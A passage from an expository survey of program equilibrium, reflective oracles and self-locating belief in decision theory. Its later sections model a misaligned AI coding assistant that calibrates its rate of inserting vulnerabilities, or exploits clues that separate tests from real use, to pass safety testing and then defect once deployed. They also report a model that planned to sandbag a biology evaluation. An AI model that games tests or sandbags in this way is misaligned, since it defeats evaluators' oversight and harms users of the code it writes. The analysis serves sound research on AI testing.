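Oesterheld (2022) shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let *q* be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If *q* is provable, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, whether it answers at once or copies what FairBot does.
3. So □*q* → *q*, and Löb's theorem gives *q*.

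PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the ε-grounded program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so nobody can prove that it always defects against one. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, θ can be as high as 0.99. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and both programs get about 1 instead of 3. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

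Programmers who choose different methods can therefore still cooperate, as long as their methods don't compare the programs' texts. This is better evidence of robustness than a program's success against itself, but the proofs use the unlimited version of FairBot.

### Which method is more practical?

In the simplest case, simulation takes much less computation than proof search. At ε = 0.01, the ε-grounded program needs 100 runs on average, while a search through every text of up to *k* characters takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try promising proofs first. If the first text it tries is the proof of mutual cooperation, it finishes almost at once. They conjecture that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues, however, consider the full search impractical. Instead of running the programs, they prove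 what the programs would do.

Proofs have advantages when the opponent is hostile. A constant defector gets only 1 against FairBot, and it can't improve on this by refusing to halt. A proof also applies directly to the real match, so an opponent gains nothing by learning to recognise simulations. But if a program's code is too tangled for a short proof, FairBot defects against it even when it would have cooperated, whereas a simulator can run tangled code as easily as tidy code. Critch and colleagues see some good in FairBot's limitation, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check.

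This difference matters most for neural networks, which are easy to run but very hard to prove things about. Proofs can still lead to cooperation when programs act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *r* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *r*. When two of these programs meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*r* − 1, or 98 per cent if *r* is 0.99. But each needs a proof about the other's probabilities, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their small programs to large language models. They hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help.

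Critch and colleagues suggest that the results might also apply to agents that don't use formal logic, as long as they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. This is still speculative. Löb's theorem requires each step to be certain, whereas a neural network's judgement about another network is at best usually right. Levine suggests that such agents may need a theory of graded confidence in statements they haven't proved.

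## Can agents that predict each other always be given consistent predictions?

Unlike FairBot, which acts only on a proof, a learning agent usually has to rely on probabilities. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume that its list of hypotheses includes the truth. When two such agents play each other, this assumption reintroduces the circularity, because each agent's list must include an agent that is reasoning about that list.

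### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about games that repeat forever. If all players reply optimally to their beliefs, and each gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. They called this probability a grain of truth because it can be tiny. It is hard to find a list of strategies that contains the best replies to itself.

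*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where consistent predictions are possible. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes the other is following some policy from a list. One policy on the list never defects first, but defects for good once somebody else does. The others do the same, except that they also start defecting at some round *t*, with one policy for every *t*. Since no policy on the list forgives a defection, the best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect for good. That reply is also on the list, so each player's beliefs allow for the policy the other actually follows.

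The example no longer works if tit for tat is added to the list of policies. Suppose a patient player thinks there is an even chance that the opponent plays tit for tat, and otherwise expects it to defect in every round after this one. With the usual payoffs, the player does best to defect now and then cooperate, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate again. No policy on the list does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperation after defecting.

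As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding the new policy to the list changes the opponent's best reply, which then has to go on the first player's list, and so on. Ending this regress requires a fixed point, a list that already contains the best replies to it.

A list of everything computable is not enough either. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that gives some weight to every environment in a very broad class, including all the computable ones. AIXI itself falls outside that class, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI.

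### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. The best-known oracle determines whether an ordinary program halts. It can't in general predict programs that consult it, so two players who each had one still couldn't always predict each other.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program *M* and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*. Let *P*(*M*) be the true probability, given how the oracle behaves. The oracle is reflective if these rules hold for every *q* and every program that halts with output 0 or 1:

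- If *P*(*M*) is greater than *q*, the oracle always answers yes.
- If *P*(*M*) is less than *q*, the oracle always answers no.
- If *P*(*M*) equals *q*, the oracle may answer either way, at random and with any probability.

Each call is a separate random draw, even if the question is the same. The third rule rescues the predictor from the program that does the opposite of its prediction:

```
def contrary():
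    if oracle(contrary, 0.5) == "yes":
        return 0
    return 1
```

Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that `contrary` outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, but then the program would never output 1. If 1 − *x* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, but then the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is therefore *x* = ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and because either answer is allowed at exactly one half, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.4 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 60 per cent of the time.

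An oracle could not always report exact probabilities correctly. A program could ask for its own probability of outputting 1, then output 1 if the reported number was at most one half and 0 otherwise, which would make every possible report false. A program with a reflective oracle can narrow down a probability by asking about one threshold after another, but the answer may be random when the probability equals the threshold.

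The definition also covers programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. Between these values its answers are not fully constrained, as if the 20 per cent of runs that never halt could be assigned either output.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

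The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which also showed that learners have a ratifiable policy to settle on. Imagine two infinite lists. The first gives the probability of a yes to every question, and the second gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Start with any pair of lists, however wrong, and collect all the acceptable revisions:

1. The revised answers must follow the oracle's three rules, with the probabilities in the old second list taken as true.
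2. The revised probability for a program comes from running it for one step and looking up the rest in the old lists. If the step is a coin toss, the result is the average of the two continuations. If the step is a call to the oracle, the old first list supplies the weights.

A reflective oracle is a pair of lists that is one of its own acceptable revisions. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a pair if the collections of revisions meet its conditions on mixtures and limits. (Because the lists are infinite, the proof needs a version of the theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952.)

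The freedom to randomise meets these conditions. As a program's listed probability falls towards one half, the answer at the threshold ½ stays yes, so yes must still be acceptable at exactly one half. By the same argument from below, no must be acceptable there too, and so must every mixture of the two. Without the mixtures, the collection would have a gap containing the only solution for `contrary`.

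This proof gives no way of finding the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a construction for any finite set of questions about programs that ask only questions in the set. They turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria supply consistent answers. With *n* questions and at most *B* oracle calls per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so the game for `contrary` has three.

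### From predictions to Nash equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the average payoffs of actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this probability is above one half. It takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. The program's description may refer to an opponent whose own question refers back to the agent, but the agent makes only one call, so it always halts.

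In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If the players choose heads with probabilities *h*₁ and *h*₂, the formula gives *h*₂ for the first player and 1 − *h*₁ for the second. So the first player asks whether *h*₂ is above one half, and the second asks whether *h*₁ is below one half. If *h*₂ were above one half, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, so *h*₂ would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming *h*₂ is below one half also leads to a contradiction, so both players must choose heads exactly half the time.

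Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can give consistent predictions to any number of players with two actions each. The players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules in answering their questions. Each player treats the others as an ordinary part of the environment. The players follow causal decision theory, so in the prisoner's dilemma they predict each other perfectly but both defect, and don't achieve the kind of cooperation that FairBot does.

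### Learning with the oracle

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix one reflective oracle and list every environment that a program with access to it can compute, counting other agents as part of the environment. Where a program might not halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability. The list then contains the agents that use it as their hypotheses, for three reasons:

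1. A program with the oracle can compute the Bayesian mixture of everything on the list, so the mixture is on the list too.
2. Such a program can also approximate the value of each action as closely as it likes.
3. Approximation can never confirm an exact tie between two actions, but the agent can compare them with one question to the oracle. In a tie, any answer will do.

So a Bayesian agent can face others as powerful as itself and still include them among its hypotheses. This should satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in repeated games whose rules the players know. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof, which the earlier paper lacked, and extends the method to more than two actions. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about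 half the time, even though Bayesian reasoning doesn't require an agent to randomise.

Earlier results had suggested that no large list could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding a small random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies makes exact ties between actions very unlikely. Rational players then don't randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can fill in outputs for programs that don't halt with enough freedom to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection for idealised agents, but the players' randomness then depends on perfect ties, which an agent with rounded estimates could not reliably detect.

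If the agents also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing its rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either agent could win every round by adapting to the other. But each started out strongly believing that departing from its policy would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else or discovers its mistake.

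Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, and then draws again. Some draws lead it to try actions it would otherwise have avoided. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents in any computable game do this, then for any ε above zero, the probability that an agent is within ε of its best achievable value tends to 1. The agents needn't know the game or even that other agents exist. They may still respond badly in situations they never reach, and the theorem doesn't specify how long learning takes.

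### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far predict everything except themselves. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle for an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. This agent's hypotheses must include its own policy, and it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself acts. The agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do.

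They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. In a simplified version of their example, each agent gives a 40 per cent probability to its opponent being an exact copy. If the opponent is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate at random half the time. The two agents are in fact copies, but neither knows this.

| Round | Probability of a copy | Expected payoff if it cooperates | Expected payoff if it defects | Both agents |
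|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.10 | 2.20 | Defect |
| 2 | 57% | 2.36 | 1.86 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 73% | 2.59 | 1.55 | Cooperate |

In the first round, both agents defect because each thinks its opponent is not likely enough to be a copy of itself. Their matching moves raise that probability, and both cooperate from then on. This is evidential decision theory, since each agent's choice is evidence about its opponent's choice but doesn't cause it.

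Meulemans and colleagues call the general result a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. They assume that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the real universe, including the agent itself. They also assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history some positive probability. Otherwise, if the agent were certain not to take an action, it could not work out what that action would be evidence for.

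They extend reflective oracles to whole universes to supply the grain of truth. They also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. Their prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two copies of one program usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives significant weight from the start to the possibility that its opponents are similar to it.

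The equilibrium requires accurate beliefs only about what actually happens. Suppose the opponent in the table is a program that defects once and then always cooperates, rather than a copy of the agent. Its moves match the agent's in every round, so the agent becomes more and more confident that it faces a copy. It keeps cooperating for 3 a round and never learns that it could have got 5 by defecting. In repeated games, ordinary Bayesian agents with a grain of truth end up playing as in a Nash equilibrium despite such untested beliefs. Embedded agents need further conditions to reach the corresponding objective equilibrium.

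### Which oracle?

Reflective oracles remove the case with no consistent prediction, but not the case with several. Here is the program that copies its prediction:

```
def conform():
    if oracle(conform, 0.5) == "yes":
        return 1
    return 0
```

The oracle may always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. Each way of answering is correct if the oracle adopts it, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

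The choice of oracle can matter a great deal in games. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. In the Battle of the Sexes from the second section, one oracle has both players pick *a*, another has both pick *b*, and a third has them mix, for an average payoff of 2/3 each. If the row player consulted the first oracle and the other player the second, each would predict the other wrongly, even though both oracles are consistent, and they would pick different actions and get nothing.

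So all the players need the same oracle, which coordinates them. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general. They think it may be reasonable for parts of a single mind or, more speculatively, for members of a common culture. The assumption is least problematic for an agent that predicts only itself and its surroundings, since it can use one oracle for both.

Oracles are free to treat programs that never halt in different ways, so the range of possible oracles is very large. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any way of assigning probabilities to future events, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Every ordinary computable assignment is available whichever oracle the agents share, but whether any other assignment is also available under every oracle is an open question.

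### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a variant of `contrary` could calculate the oracle's more likely answer instead of querying the oracle, and reliably do the opposite.

However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. This means that a program can print an endless series of guesses for each answer, and the guesses converge to the right value, although nobody can tell when they are close. The program puts all possible questions in a fixed order and works in stages:

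1. At stage *k*, it picks a probability of yes for each of the first *k* questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ and close to its previous choices.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks that nothing they have done so far contradicts the answers.
3. If no choice passes the check, it returns to an earlier stage and tries another.

Each stage has finitely many options, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at that stage. The search thereby selects one of the many oracles, but the selection is arbitrary because it depends on the order in which the search tries the options. The Thompson-sampling agents are also computable in the limit if they use this oracle.

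A real agent would have to stop the search at some stage and act, and the guarantees don't cover stopping early. The guesses at any fixed stage come from an ordinary program that halts, so a variant of `contrary` can make the guess about itself wrong. Later stages will correct that guess, but a program can make each of them wrong in the same way. Two agents that stop at different stages may also use different answers, and then they no longer share an oracle.

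## How should an agent act if it may be the simulated copy?

An agent that others simulate may not know which copy of itself it is. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the player, and the copy sees what the real player will see, then neither can be sure it is the real player. An agent's self-locating belief is the probability it assigns to being each copy, and this belief can change what the agent should do.

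### A causal reason to take one box

Suppose the player thinks it is the copy with probability *c*, and cares only about how much money the real player gets.

- If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which adds $1,000,000 to the real player's winnings.
- If it is the real player, its choice can't change the contents, and one-boxing costs $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore better when 1,000,000*c* exceeds 1,000(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If *c* is one half, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

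So even causal decision theory can recommend taking one box. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out that this involves no backward causation, because the predictor runs the copy before it makes the prediction. The idea goes back at least to Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far the idea generalises in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

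The argument fails if the copy cares about itself. A copy that wants simulated money for itself has the same reason as the real player to take both boxes. The assumption that the copy cares only about the real world is easier to defend for software than for people, since a designer who wants real-world results can build an agent that cares about nothing else. Kovarik and colleagues make this assumption and contrast it with the philosopher Adam Elga's case, in which the threat of torture inside the simulation makes Dr. Evil cooperate. That threat would not sway an agent that cares only about the real world.

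A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that a predictor may not need to emulate the player, since it might rely on a questionnaire or the player's genes instead. With Nozick's amounts, this objection works only if the player is nearly certain that the predictor doesn't simulate, because even a fraction of a 1 per cent chance that it does is enough to favour one box. Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder reply. If a prediction is sure to match what the player does, perhaps the player should treat it as a copy of themselves, however the predictor arrived at it. This is harder to accept, because a prediction written in a notebook can't think, and so can't be unsure whether it is the real player.

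### Halfing and thirding

An agent also needs a rule for setting *c*, and the two best-known rules disagree. Cooper and colleagues use a predictor that is right only 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. A player looking at the boxes could be in any of three positions:

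| Position | Probability under halfing | Probability under thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Real player, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real player, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Copy, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfing keeps the probability of tails at one half, because the player would see the boxes however the coin landed, and then divides that half between the two tails positions. Thirding gives each position a weight equal to the average number of times it occurs. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking.

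Both rules favour one-boxing with the usual amounts, but they disagree if the transparent box holds $400,000. A player who always one-boxes then averages $750,000, and one who always two-boxes averages $650,000. Under thirding, the expected gain from one-boxing is a third of $1,000,000 minus two thirds of $400,000, or about $66,667. Under halfing, it is a quarter of $1,000,000 minus three quarters of $400,000, which is a loss of $50,000. A causal decision theorist who uses halfing therefore two-boxes and does worse on average. In this problem, thirding favours the better policy whatever the amounts are.

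### The absent-minded driver

The copy and the real player resemble one person who makes the same decision twice and forgets the first time. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call such an agent absentminded, meaning that it can't distinguish between two points on the same path.

Their example is a driver who sits in a bar and plans the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, the driver can't tell which one it is or remember whether there was an earlier one. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the average payoff is

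4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose the driver reaches an exit. Under this plan, every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so by thirding this is the first exit with probability 3/5. If the driver now chooses a new *p* for this exit and any later one, the best choice is 1/3. The best choice has changed even though the driver always knew an exit would come and still wants the same things. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

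One way to reconcile them is to assume that the driver controls only the choice at the present exit and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit regardless of that choice.

- Exiting pays 4 if this is the second exit and 0 otherwise, which averages 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing pays 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, the driver later gets home with probability 1/3 and ends up at the motel with probability 2/3, which averages 2. Overall, this gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

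The two choices are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test if the agent's beliefs follow thirding. With halfing, the driver would put the probability of being at the first exit at 2/3. The expected payoff would then be 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting, so the driver would abandon the plan.

Halfing also leads to bad bets. Suppose someone flips a coin and offers an agent a bet once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each bet wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent that uses halfing accepts every time. It wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of 45 cents.

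Piccione and Rubinstein don't think either way of reasoning at the exit is always right. For software, though, it seems reasonable to hold the other choices fixed, because if two copies make separate random draws, an unusual draw in one doesn't change the draw in the other.

### Which policies causal reasoning accepts

Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend it to anything in the environment that depends on the agent's policy. Some predictors respond exactly as if they had run the agent a few times and acted on the results. The predictor in the first section, which follows the majority of three runs, is an example. With such a predictor, the agent can count each run as a place where it might be. For other predictors, a generalised form of thirding works as long as the predictor's response has a well-defined slope at every policy. In all these problems,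 the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable.

An agent that believes it may be the simulated copy takes into account how its choice affects the prediction, which an ordinary policy gradient leaves out. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a full box was worth 10 and taking both boxes added 5. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the real player expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 by one-boxing. This has the same sign as the true slope of expected reward with respect to the probability of one-boxing, which is +5, but is half the size.

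However, causal reasoning of this kind also accepts some bad policies, because it checks only whether a small shift in the policy would help. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a variant of the prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each occasion, she acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, and follows the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea could therefore be herself or any of six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable for her:

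| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best she can follow, and the middle one is the worst. Once an agent that reasons this way expects to follow the best policy, it has no reason to switch, but it needs another method to find that policy.

The approach fails when the environment responds in sudden jumps. The first section described a predictor that reads the agent's exact probability of one-boxing. If it also fills the opaque box when that probability is exactly one half, the best policy is to one-box exactly half the time. An agent will mix only if it finds both actions equally good, which depends on the amounts in the boxes. Doubling the prize may make one action better, but the best policy is still to mix equally. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps,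 no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. Roughly, they call a rule reasonable if it gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, and none to being in situations that never occur.

### How deep in the simulation am I?

In recursive joint simulation, where each simulation of the players may contain another, a player sees the rounds simulated below it but not how many levels are above it. Suppose the device runs a simulation with probability *s* at each level, and a player has just seen *m* simulated rounds.

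1. Some player sees exactly *m* rounds only if the game has at least *m* + 1 rounds, which has probability *s*ᵐ.
2. That player is *n* levels away from reality if the game has exactly *m* + 1 + *n* rounds, which has probability *s*ᵐ⁺ⁿ(1 − *s*).
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives *s*ⁿ(1 − *s*).

The answer doesn't depend on *m*. If *s* is 0.99, every player puts the probability that it is real at 1 per cent and its average depth at 99 levels, whether it has seen two rounds or two hundred. A player in a repeated game that continues with probability 0.99 has the same beliefs about how many rounds are left.

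Halfing and thirding, as used above, give the same answer here. The players are not absentminded when they act, because they observe exactly *m* rounds at only one level of any game. Kovarik and colleagues note that this would change if the players had to consent before each simulation, because every level would look the same to them at that point.

They also mention a variant of halfing that gives a different answer because it favours possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. Suppose a coin decides whether an ordinary game has one round or two. Under this rule, a player who knows it is the first round would give a second round a probability of only 1/3. Few people would accept that answer, which counts against the rule.

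### Tests that look like real use

Kovarik and colleagues argue that AI systems can be in this position more easily than people. A person who learned that they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world. An AI system could know exactly how its testers work and still not know whether a particular input is a test. It observes its surroundings through a stream of bits, which a tester can in principle make identical to what the system would receive in real use.

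*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a company and a coding assistant. On each input, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a vulnerability. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never defects in them. If it is released, customers use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect in real use.

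In a naive calculation, a misaligned assistant defects on a fixed share of inputs, such as 1 per cent. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so after a clean record, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would choose its defection rate *d* to suit the test. In the model, it gets 0 if the company doesn't release it, 1 for each defection in real use, and some smaller amount *u* for each use in which it complies. It can't tell tests from use, so the same *d* applies to both, and it maximises

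(1 − *d*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [*d* + (1 − *d*)*u*].

If *u* is 0, the best rate is 1 in 1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, introduces about 10 vulnerabilities. A clean record lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50 to only 27 per cent, not to 1 in 20,000.

The company can still limit the harm without knowing what the assistant wants. Kovařík and colleagues don't state a worst case for the company, but one follows from their set-up:

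| Defection rate | Chance of passing | Defections if released | Average defections overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

An assistant that defects at a constant rate defects at most about 3.7 times on average, because a higher rate makes it fail the tests and a lower rate does little damage. The average falls to about 1.8 after allowing for the 50 per cent chance that the assistant is aligned. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves this average.

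When *u* is 0, the assistant maximises exactly this average, so it chooses the policy that is worst for the company. Other payoffs are better for the company. If the assistant values a compliant use more than about a thousandth as much as a defection, its best policy is never to defect. If it dislikes complying as much as it likes defecting, it defects about half the time and almost certainly fails the tests.

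The bound also depends on the company noticing every defection. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can cause subtler harm while appearing to comply. A misaligned assistant would then never truly comply, and more tests would not reveal this.

### When the AI can recognise tests

If the assistant can always tell tests from real use, it complies in all 1,000 tests and defects in all 10,000 uses. Its clean test record is then no evidence about whether it is misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode.

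Even a rare clue can let the assistant pass its tests and still defect in real use. Suppose it usually can't tell the two apart, but 1 per cent of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. With *u* at 0, its best policy is to comply unless it sees such a clue. It is certain to pass and then defects about 100 times, compared with an average of 3.7 without clues. Running more tests doesn't help, because the assistant never defects in a test.

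The result is different if the clues appear only in tests. Suppose 90 per cent of the tests contain a clue and real uses never do. The assistant complies when it sees a clue, so only the other 100 tests can catch it. If it defects on about 1 per cent of the inputs without a clue, it again has a 37 per cent chance of passing, after which it defects about 100 times in real use. More tests do help in this case, but only if they contain no clue.

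In 2025 there was already some evidence that language models recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues described a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment. It planned to answer some questions wrongly, then concluded that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. The researchers described models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness, which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances, as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and expected them to improve.

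However, a model's average score at telling tests from real use could be falsely reassuring. An assistant that sees a clue in 1 per cent of real uses and otherwise answers "test" would be right 50.5 per cent of the time on an even mix of tests and uses. That is barely better than guessing, but the clue is enough for the assistant to defeat the 1,000 tests.

### Computing what a strategic agent would do

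These examples are small enough to solve by hand. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 61 larger problems in which an agent forgets things it once knew. In some of them, a tester simulates an agent, possibly several times, and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. The harder versions have several scenarios and several rounds of deployment, so an agent may behave well in one scenario because it hopes to reach another where it would gain more by misbehaving.

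In the simplest example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed, 1 for acting well, and 0 if a simulation catches it. The tester runs up to two simulations and decides on each with probability 4/5. If the agent acts well with probability *g*, its average payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)(10 − 9*g*),

where the first bracket is the chance of being deployed. The agent does best at a *g* of about 0.55, which pays 2.43. Always acting badly pays 2, and small changes from there make the payoff slightly worse, so this policy is ratifiable too.

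Finding the best policy in large problems is computationally hard. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on only 28 per cent of the benchmark. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also tried methods that look for a ratifiable policy by improving a policy step by step until no small change helps. These include gradient methods and regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better the agent would have done by taking them in the past.

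| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its advantage is smaller on the simulation problems for which they list individual results. All the step-by-step methods reached the same values on those problems, and on the largest, with about four million nodes, regret matching+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. The comparison also favors AMSGrad, because Tewolde and colleagues ran it with 27 different settings and kept the best.

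On every listed problem that Gurobi finished solving, the step-by-step methods also found the best policy. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all of these methods stop at a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. A tester who used these methods to predict a misaligned agent's behaviour could therefore underestimate what the agent might achieve. The tester would also have to specify the agent's payoffs and which situations look alike to it, and both are uncertain for a real AI system.

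## How do programs written by people and language models fare?

Theory can show that two programs are in equilibrium, but not that anyone would write them. Several tournaments have tested programs that people submitted, and since 2025 researchers have run similar games with language models.

### A tournament that random programs won

In 2013 Alex Mennen invited people to submit programs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 21 entries was a function written in Scheme that received its opponent's code, and it played one round against every other entry. A program that didn't answer within ten seconds got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff of facing a defector. So nobody could raise their score by looping forever or by making an opponent loop.

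The three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that attempts to analyse code had failed badly. But luck had a large effect on the results. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the winner placed third on average, and the other two random programs placed sixth and seventh.

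The two programs that led the reruns rarely cooperated either. One cooperated only with unconditional cooperators. Against all other programs it waited nine seconds and then defected, so any program that ran it twice would time out. The other was a variant of the ε-grounded FairBot, which entrants had discussed five years before Oesterheld published it. Its programmer had expected that there would be many similar entries it could cooperate with, but it defected every time in the official run.

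Many entries ran their opponents' code, with mixed success. They couldn't predict the real move of an opponent that chose randomly. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs. The program that came last searched its opponent's code for certain words, which worked no better. It cooperated if the code contained "quine", or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread", so it cooperated with a one-line defector.

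### Simulating the rest of the match

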